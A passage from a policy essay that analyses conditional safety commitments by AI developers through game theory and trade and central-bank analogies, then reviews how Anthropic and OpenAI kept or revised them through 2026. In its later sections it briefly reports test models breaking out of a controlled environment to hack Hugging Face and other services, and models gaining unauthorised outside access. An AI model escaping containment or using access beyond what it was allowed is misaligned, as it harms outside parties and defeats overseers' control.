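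OpenAI's framework has a similar pair of exits. The marginal-risk section sets four conditions, while the Safety Advisory Group's baseline comparison requires no special notice. If companies prefer the less demanding exit, as governments did, OpenAI will mostly rely on the baseline comparison, and the four conditions will seldom apply.

Later work on trade adds other limits. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a system in which governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but have to verify their circumstances, at some cost, before they exceed it. The equivalent in a safety framework would be a fixed minimum of safeguards that a developer could go below only with proof. OpenAI's minimum isn't fixed, since it depends on the rival's safeguards. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger,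 2005) considers governments that know their own political pressures better than anyone else does. Limiting how soon such a government can use the escape clause again can help, since it then has to save the clause for when it really needs it. None of OpenAI's four conditions limits repeated use or requires the company to restore its safeguards afterwards.

The comparison with trade is imperfect because industry lobbying rises and falls, while racing pressure may last for years, and a developer with several rivals could be able to invoke a loosening clause most of the time. The world can also recover from a bad tariff, but perhaps not from a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Arms control is closer in that respect, and Rosendorff and Milner observe that its treaties have rarely allowed temporary escape, though some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They attribute this to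 steadier domestic politics, not to the greater danger. An AI developer faces volatile pressure, as trade ministers do, but a lapse could do far more harm, so the penalty for using its escape clause should probably be much heavier than in trade.

### Who makes a broken promise expensive

Governments also promise low inflation and are then tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that hands monetary policy to a strict central banker but can still overrule or dismiss the banker if it accepts the political damage. In an extreme crisis, the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from stepping in, as Lohmann (2003) explained in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* The government therefore never suffers the damage, but the prospect of it keeps policy strict in ordinary times. *How Independent Should a Central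 Bank Be?* describes the resulting central bank as responding proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position, because the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. In a close race, its members might recommend whatever they think the leaders will accept. Competition would then have changed the decision, but outsiders wouldn't see the leaders overrule the group or invoke the clause. An unused clause is therefore weak evidence that rivals' conduct has had no effect.

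Lohmann's later essay argues that breaking a commitment is politically damaging when an audience notices and can punish it. A couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives can't disagree afterwards about what they promised, as they could if they had only discussed marriage over dinner. Voters can throw a government out but punish crudely because they don't follow the details of monetary policy, while specialists can recognise a good excuse but have less power. Lohmann wants institutions to answer to people who can punish a lapse and will forgive a justified one. Germany's central bank regularly missed its target for the money supply, explained why to specialists, and kept its reputation.

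If observers forgive a developer that has a good reason, *R* is low when it has one, and the developer hardly needs an escape clause. The clause matters more when the audience is unforgiving or the reason is poor. The German bank's audience included voters as well as specialists, and the voters were ready to punish a government that let inflation run out of control. The closest readers of safety frameworks, however, are mostly specialists, and we can't tell from theory whether anyone with more power would punish a developer.

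### Two developers watching each other

The one-developer model treats rivals' conduct as outside the developer's influence, but rivals can react to a promise. Suppose two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
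| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the developer is certain to hold back, the rival gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back, so it races. If the developer makes a binding promise of "I restrain if you do", the rival gets 4 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. Schelling describes this sort of commitment as both a promise and a threat. The developer threatens to race if the rival races, which is easy to believe because the developer would then get 2 instead of 0. It also promises to hold back if the rival does, which requires a penalty of more than 1 for breaking the promise, since racing alone would bring the developer 5 instead of 4.

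This is the best theoretical argument for the defenders, but it leaves out an advantage of the unconditional promise. An unconditional promise, if kept, guarantees one careful developer, while a conditional promise results in two or none. One careful developer is much better than none for dangers such as loss of control, where each developer's safeguards reduce the total risk separately.

An unconditional promise with a moderate penalty can also work like a conditional one. Suppose breaking the promise lowers the developer's payoff by 1.5, and the developer chooses after seeing what the rival does. If the rival holds back, the developer keeps its promise, because it gets 4 for keeping it and 3.5 for breaking it. If the rival races, the developer breaks its promise, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. A rival that understands this will hold back. Anthropic's old policy may have worked this way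 for anyone who shared Karnofsky's view that no company would pause alone, but rivals don't have to guess when the condition is written down.

Two developers with conditional promises can still get stuck if each waits for the other. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race and includes a strategy that plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Two developers who both follow this strategy without mistakes stay safe throughout, but they would race throughout if both started by racing and then copied each other. OpenAI's clause has the better starting point because it begins with full safeguards and allows cuts. Anthropic's tightening clauses begin with its own lower plan and require evidence about rivals before they apply. Without that evidence, Anthropic can stay at the lower level without invoking any clause, and doing so has almost no direct consequences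 for it.

Making such promises binding on both sides raises a legal problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a proposal in which several developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of them fails its tests. This may work like an agreement among competitors to limit output, which antitrust law restricts. Pausing to comply with a law would not violate antitrust law. A developer takes less legal risk if it publishes its own condition and acts alone, but then its rival has no contract to enforce.

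### Misreading a rival

The conditional promise works only if the developer can tell what its rival is doing. Let *q* be the chance that the developer mistakes restraint for racing, and *m* the chance that it fails to notice racing. A rival that holds back gets 4 if the developer reads it correctly and 0 if not, so it expects 4(1 − *q*). A rival that races gets 5 if the developer misses it and 2 if not, so it expects 5*m* + 2(1 − *m*), or 2 + 3*m*. The rival therefore holds back only if 4(1 − *q*) > 2 + 3*m*.

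| Chance of missing a rival's racing (*m*) | Chance of misreading restraint (*q*) must be below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 67% or more | No value is low enough |

Both errors are likely. GovAI's researchers found that developers tend to overlook their rivals' safeguards, which raises *q*. A rival can also use a dangerous model in-house for months without telling anyone, which raises *m*.

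The burden of proof affects which error is more common. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it loosens anything, so it will seldom punish a careful rival but may miss careless ones. If *q* is 5% and *m* is 50%, the rival expects 3.8 from holding back and 3.5 from racing, so it holds back. Anthropic needs strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so it will seldom miss a careless rival but may punish careful ones. If *q* is 50% and *m* is 5%, the rival expects 2 from holding back and 2.15 from racing, so it races. With these payoffs, OpenAI's burden of proof gives rivals a better reason to be careful, provided that loosening would make OpenAI a tougher competitor.

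Smaller steps would limit the harm from mistakes. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, but if they take turns making small donations, neither risks more than one small donation. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard comes closest to this, because it concerns one measure at a time and a single careful rival can trigger it. It may be the easiest of the company's three scenarios to use, although it looks like the weakest.

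### When racing frightens the racers

In the two-developer game, the rival prefers racing alone to joint restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that countries may not have this preference if they expect the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence to outweigh the benefits of supremacy, although it sees limited room for a moratorium at present. Suppose fear of catastrophe lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. The rival now prefers joint restraint, which is worth 4, but it will still race if it expects the developer to race. An unconditional promise removes that worry, and it has no escape clause that a misreading could trigger. The case for conditional promises is therefore strongest against rivals that care more about winning than about the danger.

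Fear of a disaster can slow a race even when no firm has promised anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and permanent racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

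Pacing together, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, beats racing together only if the disaster rate exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If racing makes profits grow at 40% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, pacing gives up 20 percentage points of growth, so the effective disaster rate has to be above 20% a year. A leading firm in this model may stop and let its rival catch up, because the rival will then have the same reason to stop. This counts against the claim that careless firms always set the pace when careful ones pause, but only if the rival recognises the danger. Keeping AI models secret makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

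A higher risk of catastrophe can also weaken the threat in a conditional promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a monitored pause between two countries, each of which threatens to restart if the other cheats. The threat is credible only if the strategic value a country would recover, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds the added costs and risk of restarting. In the paper's illustrative example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race, and the threat is credible because the first quantity is 1.2 and the second is 0.8. If that chance were above about 53%, with everything else the same, restarting would no longer be worthwhile, and a country that cheated could expect the other to stay paused.

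Each firm may also prefer to stop second. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and news of it travels slowly. It finds that better monitoring can at first make cooperation harder, because a firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In one example with an extremely dangerous technology and very little trust, both firms might agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes less than about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between those values, they race until disaster. Anthropic's demand for strong evidence about its rivals resembles this strategy, and if every developer adopted it, none would stop first.

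### More companies, outsiders and customers

When there are more than two developers, a promise to show restraint "if all the others do" fails as soon as one of them races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that extra competitors strengthen the incentive to race, and that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. In its baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if labs race and 4.1% if they all coordinate their pace. Making every lab devote a 25% share to safety lowers the chance under racing only to 53.6%. The exact numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the gap suggests that safeguards can't fully make up for uncontrolled speed.

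Safety promises can help even though some companies have made none, because they make those companies easier to identify. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which some unsafe developers refuse to join a safety agreement and others join and break it. Safe developers can recognise the refusers and treat them differently, while those who join and break their word face a penalty under the agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI can recognise a company without a safety framework, but their own policies have no built-in penalty for breaking them.

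Customers may also pay for safety, which would change both models. If a developer's reputation for care brings in 6 of extra business while its rivals race, restraint costs it 4 instead of 10, and even a promise with an *R* of 5 holds. In the two-developer game, a bonus of 1.5 would make restraint worth 5.5 to the rival, compared with 5 for racing alone, so the rival would hold back even if the developer had promised unconditional restraint. A hospital or bank might pay that much for a model that is harder to misuse, but customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

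## Whether unconditional promises have survived competition

Anthropic's first safety framework is the clearest case of a frontier developer promising to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The promise lasted 29 months, from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026. Anthropic withdrew it before competition forced the company to choose between keeping it and breaking it, so the case is limited evidence for or against either side's predictions. Most of the other voluntary promises with a measurable record required much smaller sacrifices, and companies kept them unevenly.

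### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the safety procedures its models' abilities required. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning early enough that effective compute could grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous.

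Anthropic promised to stop training a model if it set off a warning before the next level of safeguards was ready. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic initially rejected the marginal-risk argument, which it adopted a year later. It wrote in a footnote that it would not include other companies' language models in the baseline for judging its own, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". It added that if other models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do the same. Apart from an exception for an extreme emergency, the promise was about as unconditional as a voluntary promise can be.

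Anthropic also advertised its commitment to pause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies. The company described its protocols as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable.

### What employees told outsiders

Habryka first complained to Anthropic's staff that the company had broken an informal assurance not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many employees denied that Anthropic had given that assurance. But they told him that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Some said Anthropic was aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve that.

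Those conversations were private, but one exchange was public. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that the text had always left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't.

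Hubinger's defence fits the literal question he was answering, but it is harder to reconcile with the impression that he and others left. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, says that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part. His admission makes it difficult to dismiss Habryka's account as one man's misunderstanding, though Habryka says Karnofsky had always been more careful.

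Thomas also says that by January 2025 staff could read early discussions of something like the new policy. Anthropic was therefore considering a replacement for more than a year while the old promise remained its public policy.

### How the promise worked while it was in force

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run other rounds without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had put safety at much risk, which is plausible. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and stopped requiring the fixed margin.

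Several other parts of the 2023 policy also changed before the promise to pause did.

| Promise of September 2023 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025; withdrew the promise in February 2026 |
| Leave rivals' models out of the baseline | Said in October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
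| Test at least every three months | Moved to six months in October 2024 |
| Require ASL-3 safeguards at early signs that a model could replicate itself | Turned this threshold into a checkpoint for further testing in October 2024 |
| Define tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needs ASL-3 | Replaced this in October 2024; later named higher thresholds, but without the detailed warning tests |

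The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the last of these when Claude Opus 4 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him the 2023 text was "outdated" and objected to the idea that the company could change its policy at any time, saying it had a defined process for doing so. Some of the changes had good reasons, but anyone relying on the 2023 version would have had to check every revision to find out which promises remained.

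Anthropic best fulfilled the promise on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The company had more than 100 security controls in place, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights. This was how the policy was meant to work, with safeguards ready at launch and applied even when the company was unsure they were needed.

Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Until 14 May, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, also excluded any insider who had access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised protection against insiders without such access.

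Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the revision was minor, because the excluded group might include a large share of the technical staff. He suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise the company had little reason to change the standard that week. If so, Anthropic might have been breaking its policy before the revision. Greenblatt acknowledged that it may have complied through temporary measures, and he welcomed the new safeguards.

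According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's justification was that model theft adds little to the danger of amateurs making weapons. He had some sympathy for this argument but thought theft mattered much more for models that could speed up AI research, which the same security standard also covered.

A later argument between Habryka and an Anthropic employee showed how hard it was to tell what the company had promised. Habryka thought that the employee's reading of "insider" would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, including staff at the cloud companies that host Claude, and that most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee took the footnote to mean people with authorised access to the weights, but even after asking around wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it more broadly. They never agreed on whether the company was complying.

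Anthropic improved its security a good deal because of the promise, but it also lowered the standard shortly before it had to meet it. The timing suggests that both changes narrowed the gap between its safeguards and the standard, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic didn't cite competition as a reason for lowering the standard, so competitive pressure is at most a guess about the motive.

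### The withdrawal and the dispute over it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. Karnofsky and the company gave competition and unreachable safeguards as the reasons. Most news outlets reported the change as a retreat. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising a report in *Time*, said Anthropic had pledged never to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It also said Amodei and the board had approved the change unanimously. According to Semafor, Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' capability "far outstripped safety research".

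The first description is a little too strict and the second too loose. In 2023 Anthropic promised to have specified safeguards ready and to stop if it didn't. That promise is less than a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't depend on a wide gap. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on which version of the policy one reads. The policy always had a revision procedure, and Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be "a living document". Karnofsky says he would never have agreed to change only the details of such an experimental policy. He thinks the year it took to produce the new version shows that the company can't revise its commitments whenever it likes.

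Critics answer that people expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the link between dangerous abilities and a pause. The 2023 wording supports them, because Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental" and mentioned a "substantial loosening" only in connection with an extreme emergency. Nobody claimed that such an emergency existed in February 2026.

By then, though, that passage was no longer in force. Since October 2024, the procedure had allowed the board to approve changes without an emergency, and a footnote to that provision contained the competitor clause. Anthropic followed the rules it had in 2026, but they were weaker than the ones it published in 2023, so people who joined, praised or defended the company because of the original text have a fair complaint.

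Anthropic now describes its old policy much as critics do. In the current version of the policy, it says the previous one committed it to reducing its models' risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is accurate for 2023, but it leaves out the October 2024 footnote that had already made the commitment conditional.

### A promise withdrawn before its test

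If Anthropic is right that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", the company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

This weakens the defenders' claim that no frontier developer would pause alone because of a voluntary policy, since Anthropic's leaders removed the policy before anyone could find out. Some of them already believed that a pause would be a mistake, so the withdrawal shows that they acted on this belief, not that it was correct. The case better supports a more modest claim, that Anthropic kept its promise when the safeguards were achievable at what it considered a reasonable cost and rewrote the promise when it expected the next set to be out of reach.

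Yudkowsky's prediction that companies renege "as soon as the bill comes due" doesn't quite fit either, because Anthropic withdrew its promise before the promise required it to pause. A company that thought nothing of breaking its word could have kept the old text for the good publicity and ignored the promise later. Withdrawing early suggests that Anthropic expected an open breach to hurt it. Critics can fairly say that this makes no difference to anyone who was counting on a pause.

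The earlier model of a developer choosing between restraint, an escape clause and a broken promise also left out the option of rewriting the promise. Suppose the developer would lose 10 from restraint when rivals race and 12 from breaking the promise. It would then keep an unconditional promise. But if it can rewrite the promise in advance and lose only 4, it will do that instead. The option to rewrite turns the unconditional promise into one with an escape clause, and the developer loses 4 by using it. The promise restrains the developer only if breaking it and rewriting it would each mean a loss of more than 10.

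Anthropic replaced its whole policy without invoking the escape clause in its footnote. Deleting the footnote in 2025 would not have saved the promise to pause, because the company could still have ended the promise by revising the policy. Critics who want unconditional promises therefore also need a way to make them hard to rewrite, such as a contract or a law. Anthropic's record can't show whether such a promise would survive competition.

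### Other voluntary promises

The longest record comes from commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. These included testing models, protecting their weights and sharing information, and did not depend on what rivals did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies against a rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 60%.

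These six companies scored highest even though they include the ones racing hardest, which suggests that competition is not the main reason companies neglect their promises. But they also publish more about their safety work than others do, and the rubric gives credit only for what is public. Most of the promises also demanded little. A company that writes a report on its model's weaknesses gives up much less than one that stops training for six months. The study also found that many of the commitments were vague and that the White House had set up no way to monitor them, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a broken promise.

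In May 2024, companies made a more demanding set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories that the paper counts, had not done so by late 2025. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise in this field to keep, yet 40% of the companies had not kept it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had already counted twelve published frameworks in May 2025, so the companies seem to have made little progress over the following months.

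It is harder to tell whether the twelve companies that published a framework followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the documents, not the companies' conduct, on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The wording was often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to hire outsiders to check their compliance, but Anthropic's outside review covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

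The Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The promise makes no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed it, and all three have since included clauses in their frameworks that depend on what competitors do. They could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may take other models into account when it does. But that reading leaves very little of the promise, and a government official who heard the promise in Seoul would probably not have understood it that way.

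OpenAI made a more demanding promise in July 2023. Over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise specified an amount and didn't depend on what rivals did, and it committed the resource an AI company most needs for its products. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead the research team, resigned and said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

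This is the best evidence for the defenders' view that costly unconditional promises tend to fail, but it is only one case, and OpenAI didn't attribute the failure to a competitor. The team was competing with OpenAI's own products for chips, which is an indirect form of racing pressure.

Safety reporting on new models also slipped in 2025. Lovely noted that Google DeepMind released its flagship model that spring without publishing a safety report for weeks, and that the first version, published in April, had few details. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A late report harms the public less than a missing safeguard, but it arrives after people have started using the model, too late to affect the decision to release it. Delays like these also suggest that a company may neglect a promise under little competitive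 pressure, since keeping this one would apparently have held up the release by only a few weeks.

### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

Nobody has measured how much the withdrawal hurt Anthropic, and measuring it would be difficult because the company was in a public confrontation with the US Department of War in the same period. Some of its harshest critics on the scaling policy, including Mowshowitz and Lovely, praised it for not backing down in that dispute. Any change in its reputation that spring could have come from either event.

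The change caused some regret inside Anthropic, but there is little evidence of a revolt. Thomas wrote that he had felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, though he argued that the new one was better. One critic outside the company said people had made career decisions because of the promise, though Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. People who turned down a job elsewhere in 2023 because they believed Anthropic would pause may not want to say so publicly, particularly if they still work at Anthropic.

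Anthropic had benefited from the promise before it became a burden. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether the company had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas agreed that it had helped somewhat with recruitment, though he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He declined to comment on fundraising. Anthropic kept the employees and goodwill it had gained by 2026, so even after a moderate loss of trust, it could have been better off than if it had never made the promise.

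There is no clear sign that customers minded. Business clients such as KPMG, which is making Claude available to more than 276,000 employees, have practical reasons to care about misuse and reliability. They have much less reason to choose a supplier because it might stop training its next model. By November 2026 Anthropic was also amending the prospectus for its public share offering. A company that had lost investors' confidence would be unlikely to get that far, although this doesn't show whether some investors had lowered their valuation of it.

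The damage is easiest to see among people who follow AI safety closely. Habryka and Mowshowitz no longer accept Anthropic's new promises as commitments. Max Tegmark mocked the change by portraying the company as promising to keep all its safety promises and then adding "Nvm". Others said they had lost no trust because they had never believed the policy. These critics matter to Anthropic because they are potential recruits and explain its policies to outsiders, but they can't vote out its board or cancel a large contract.

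The effect on Anthropic's influence over policy is the least certain. The company had hoped to show legislators that strict rules were workable by following them first. Karnofsky himself thinks governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. By that reasoning, Anthropic has made a mandatory pause harder to propose, because no leading developer now binds itself to one. He expects Anthropic to help with smaller measures instead, such as public risk reports, which it still publishes.

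## How developers have acted with the clauses in force

Critics of escape clauses expect developers to invoke the clauses or quietly rely on them, lower their standards together, and never pause when pausing would mean a substantial loss. Defenders expect developers to keep the more modest promises they now make, disclose any departure from them, and sometimes hold back despite such a loss.

Karnofsky himself doubts that a voluntary policy would make any frontier developer pause alone, which complicates the defenders' last prediction. His view is consistent with a company freely choosing to pause, but if a company pauses because its framework requires it, that suggests firm rules work better than he thinks. Commercial, security or political motives might also explain either kind of pause.

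### No developer has announced using a loosening clause

OpenAI's clause had been in force for almost twenty months by early December 2026, and the company does not appear to have invoked it. A formal use should be easy to spot, since the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards. Anthropic never invoked its 2024 footnote either, and dropped it in February 2026.

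This matters because one rival has arguably met the trigger. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cyber capability in February 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of about March or April on cyber tasks, and GLM-5.3's predecessor had refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks. So by October at the latest, another developer had probably released a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. The comparison is inexact because Epoch's tests differ from OpenAI's thresholds and OpenAI may have treated its February model as High out of caution.

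OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards over the same months, and says it strengthened them with every launch after February. In its own tests of attempts to get round the restrictions, its new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of a loosening clause, and OpenAI did the opposite of what critics feared. But the test was fairly easy. OpenAI's newest models were well ahead of the open ones, so lowering their safeguards would probably have failed the condition about overall risk. After its own serious security failure in July 2026, OpenAI would also have struggled to defend weaker cyber protections in public. OpenAI may be more tempted to use the clause when a careless rival's model is as good as its own.

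OpenAI could also be relying on rivals' models without saying so. This is harder to rule out, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce when those models affect its routine judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. When it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, it cited its tests of refusals, monitoring and the model's behaviour, and didn't mention rivals' models. That is mildly reassuring, though a company relying on its rivals' carelessness would have little reason to disclose it.

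### OpenAI slows work on Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and several other services. Astra was not one of those models, but on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from separate tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the finding as preliminary and had not yet classified the model as Critical. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows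 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A significant number of other projects remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

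OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. The rating meant that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm to allow a release. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 15 September.

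### Whether OpenAI's framework caused the pause

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development if a model reached the Critical level before the company had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed work on Astra but never stopped it completely, and the order of events helped it comply. It set new security requirements, restarted its largest run, and four days later announced that it had classed Astra as Critical and found its safeguards adequate. OpenAI therefore never publicly classed Astra as Critical while admitting that it lacked sufficient protection.

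A strict reader could argue that the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered all work on the model. A more generous reader could answer that OpenAI started restricting the work 25 days before it made a final decision about the threshold. Both readings fit the text, because OpenAI decides when it has enough evidence to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky argues that people avoid admitting that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are severe. The episode counts against the strongest version of this argument, because OpenAI's policy attached a halt to the Critical level and its staff still said within days that they couldn't rule that level out. But OpenAI expected to fix the problem in weeks, whereas Karnofsky was worried about pauses that could last for years. OpenAI also made the final designation only when doing so would no longer block a release.

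OpenAI's own chronology makes the Hugging Face incident look like the main cause of the two-week pause, although the company told reporters that the new measures were not a direct reaction to it. In its September account, OpenAI says it paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. A company whose models had just attacked outsiders would need to do that with or without a safety framework. Forlini later reported that OpenAI had also taken a week to learn of the hack. The possible Critical finding better explains the restrictions on Astra and the delayed release.

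### What the pause cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause.

OpenAI's continuing burden may be larger than the two weeks it lost, a one-time delay equal to about 4% of a year. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, for as long as OpenAI keeps it in place.

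OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience to its customers. It warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Such interruptions can send customers elsewhere. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, while responding to the July attack, used an open Chinese model after Anthropic's models refused to help.

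OpenAI accepted these costs while its closest rival, Anthropic, kept going. Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause six months earlier, and on 14 August it had said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. OpenAI still released a leading model in September, so Anthropic's warning that a paused developer loses its influence doesn't seem to apply to pauses of a few weeks.

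Other motives probably contributed to the pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but would have lost more researchers without a pause. The restricted release also suited OpenAI's business plans. The company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and its first testers included organisations that protect important infrastructure. These motives don't make the pause insincere, but they mean OpenAI may have given up less than the delay suggests.

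OpenAI did mention rivals, but as a reason for more caution. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). He also told Forlini that it was important to start building tools to coordinate this sort of pacing between laboratories and between countries. OpenAI had a good opportunity that week to cite its rivals as a reason for going ahead, but it did not do so.

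### The framework OpenAI has yet to replace

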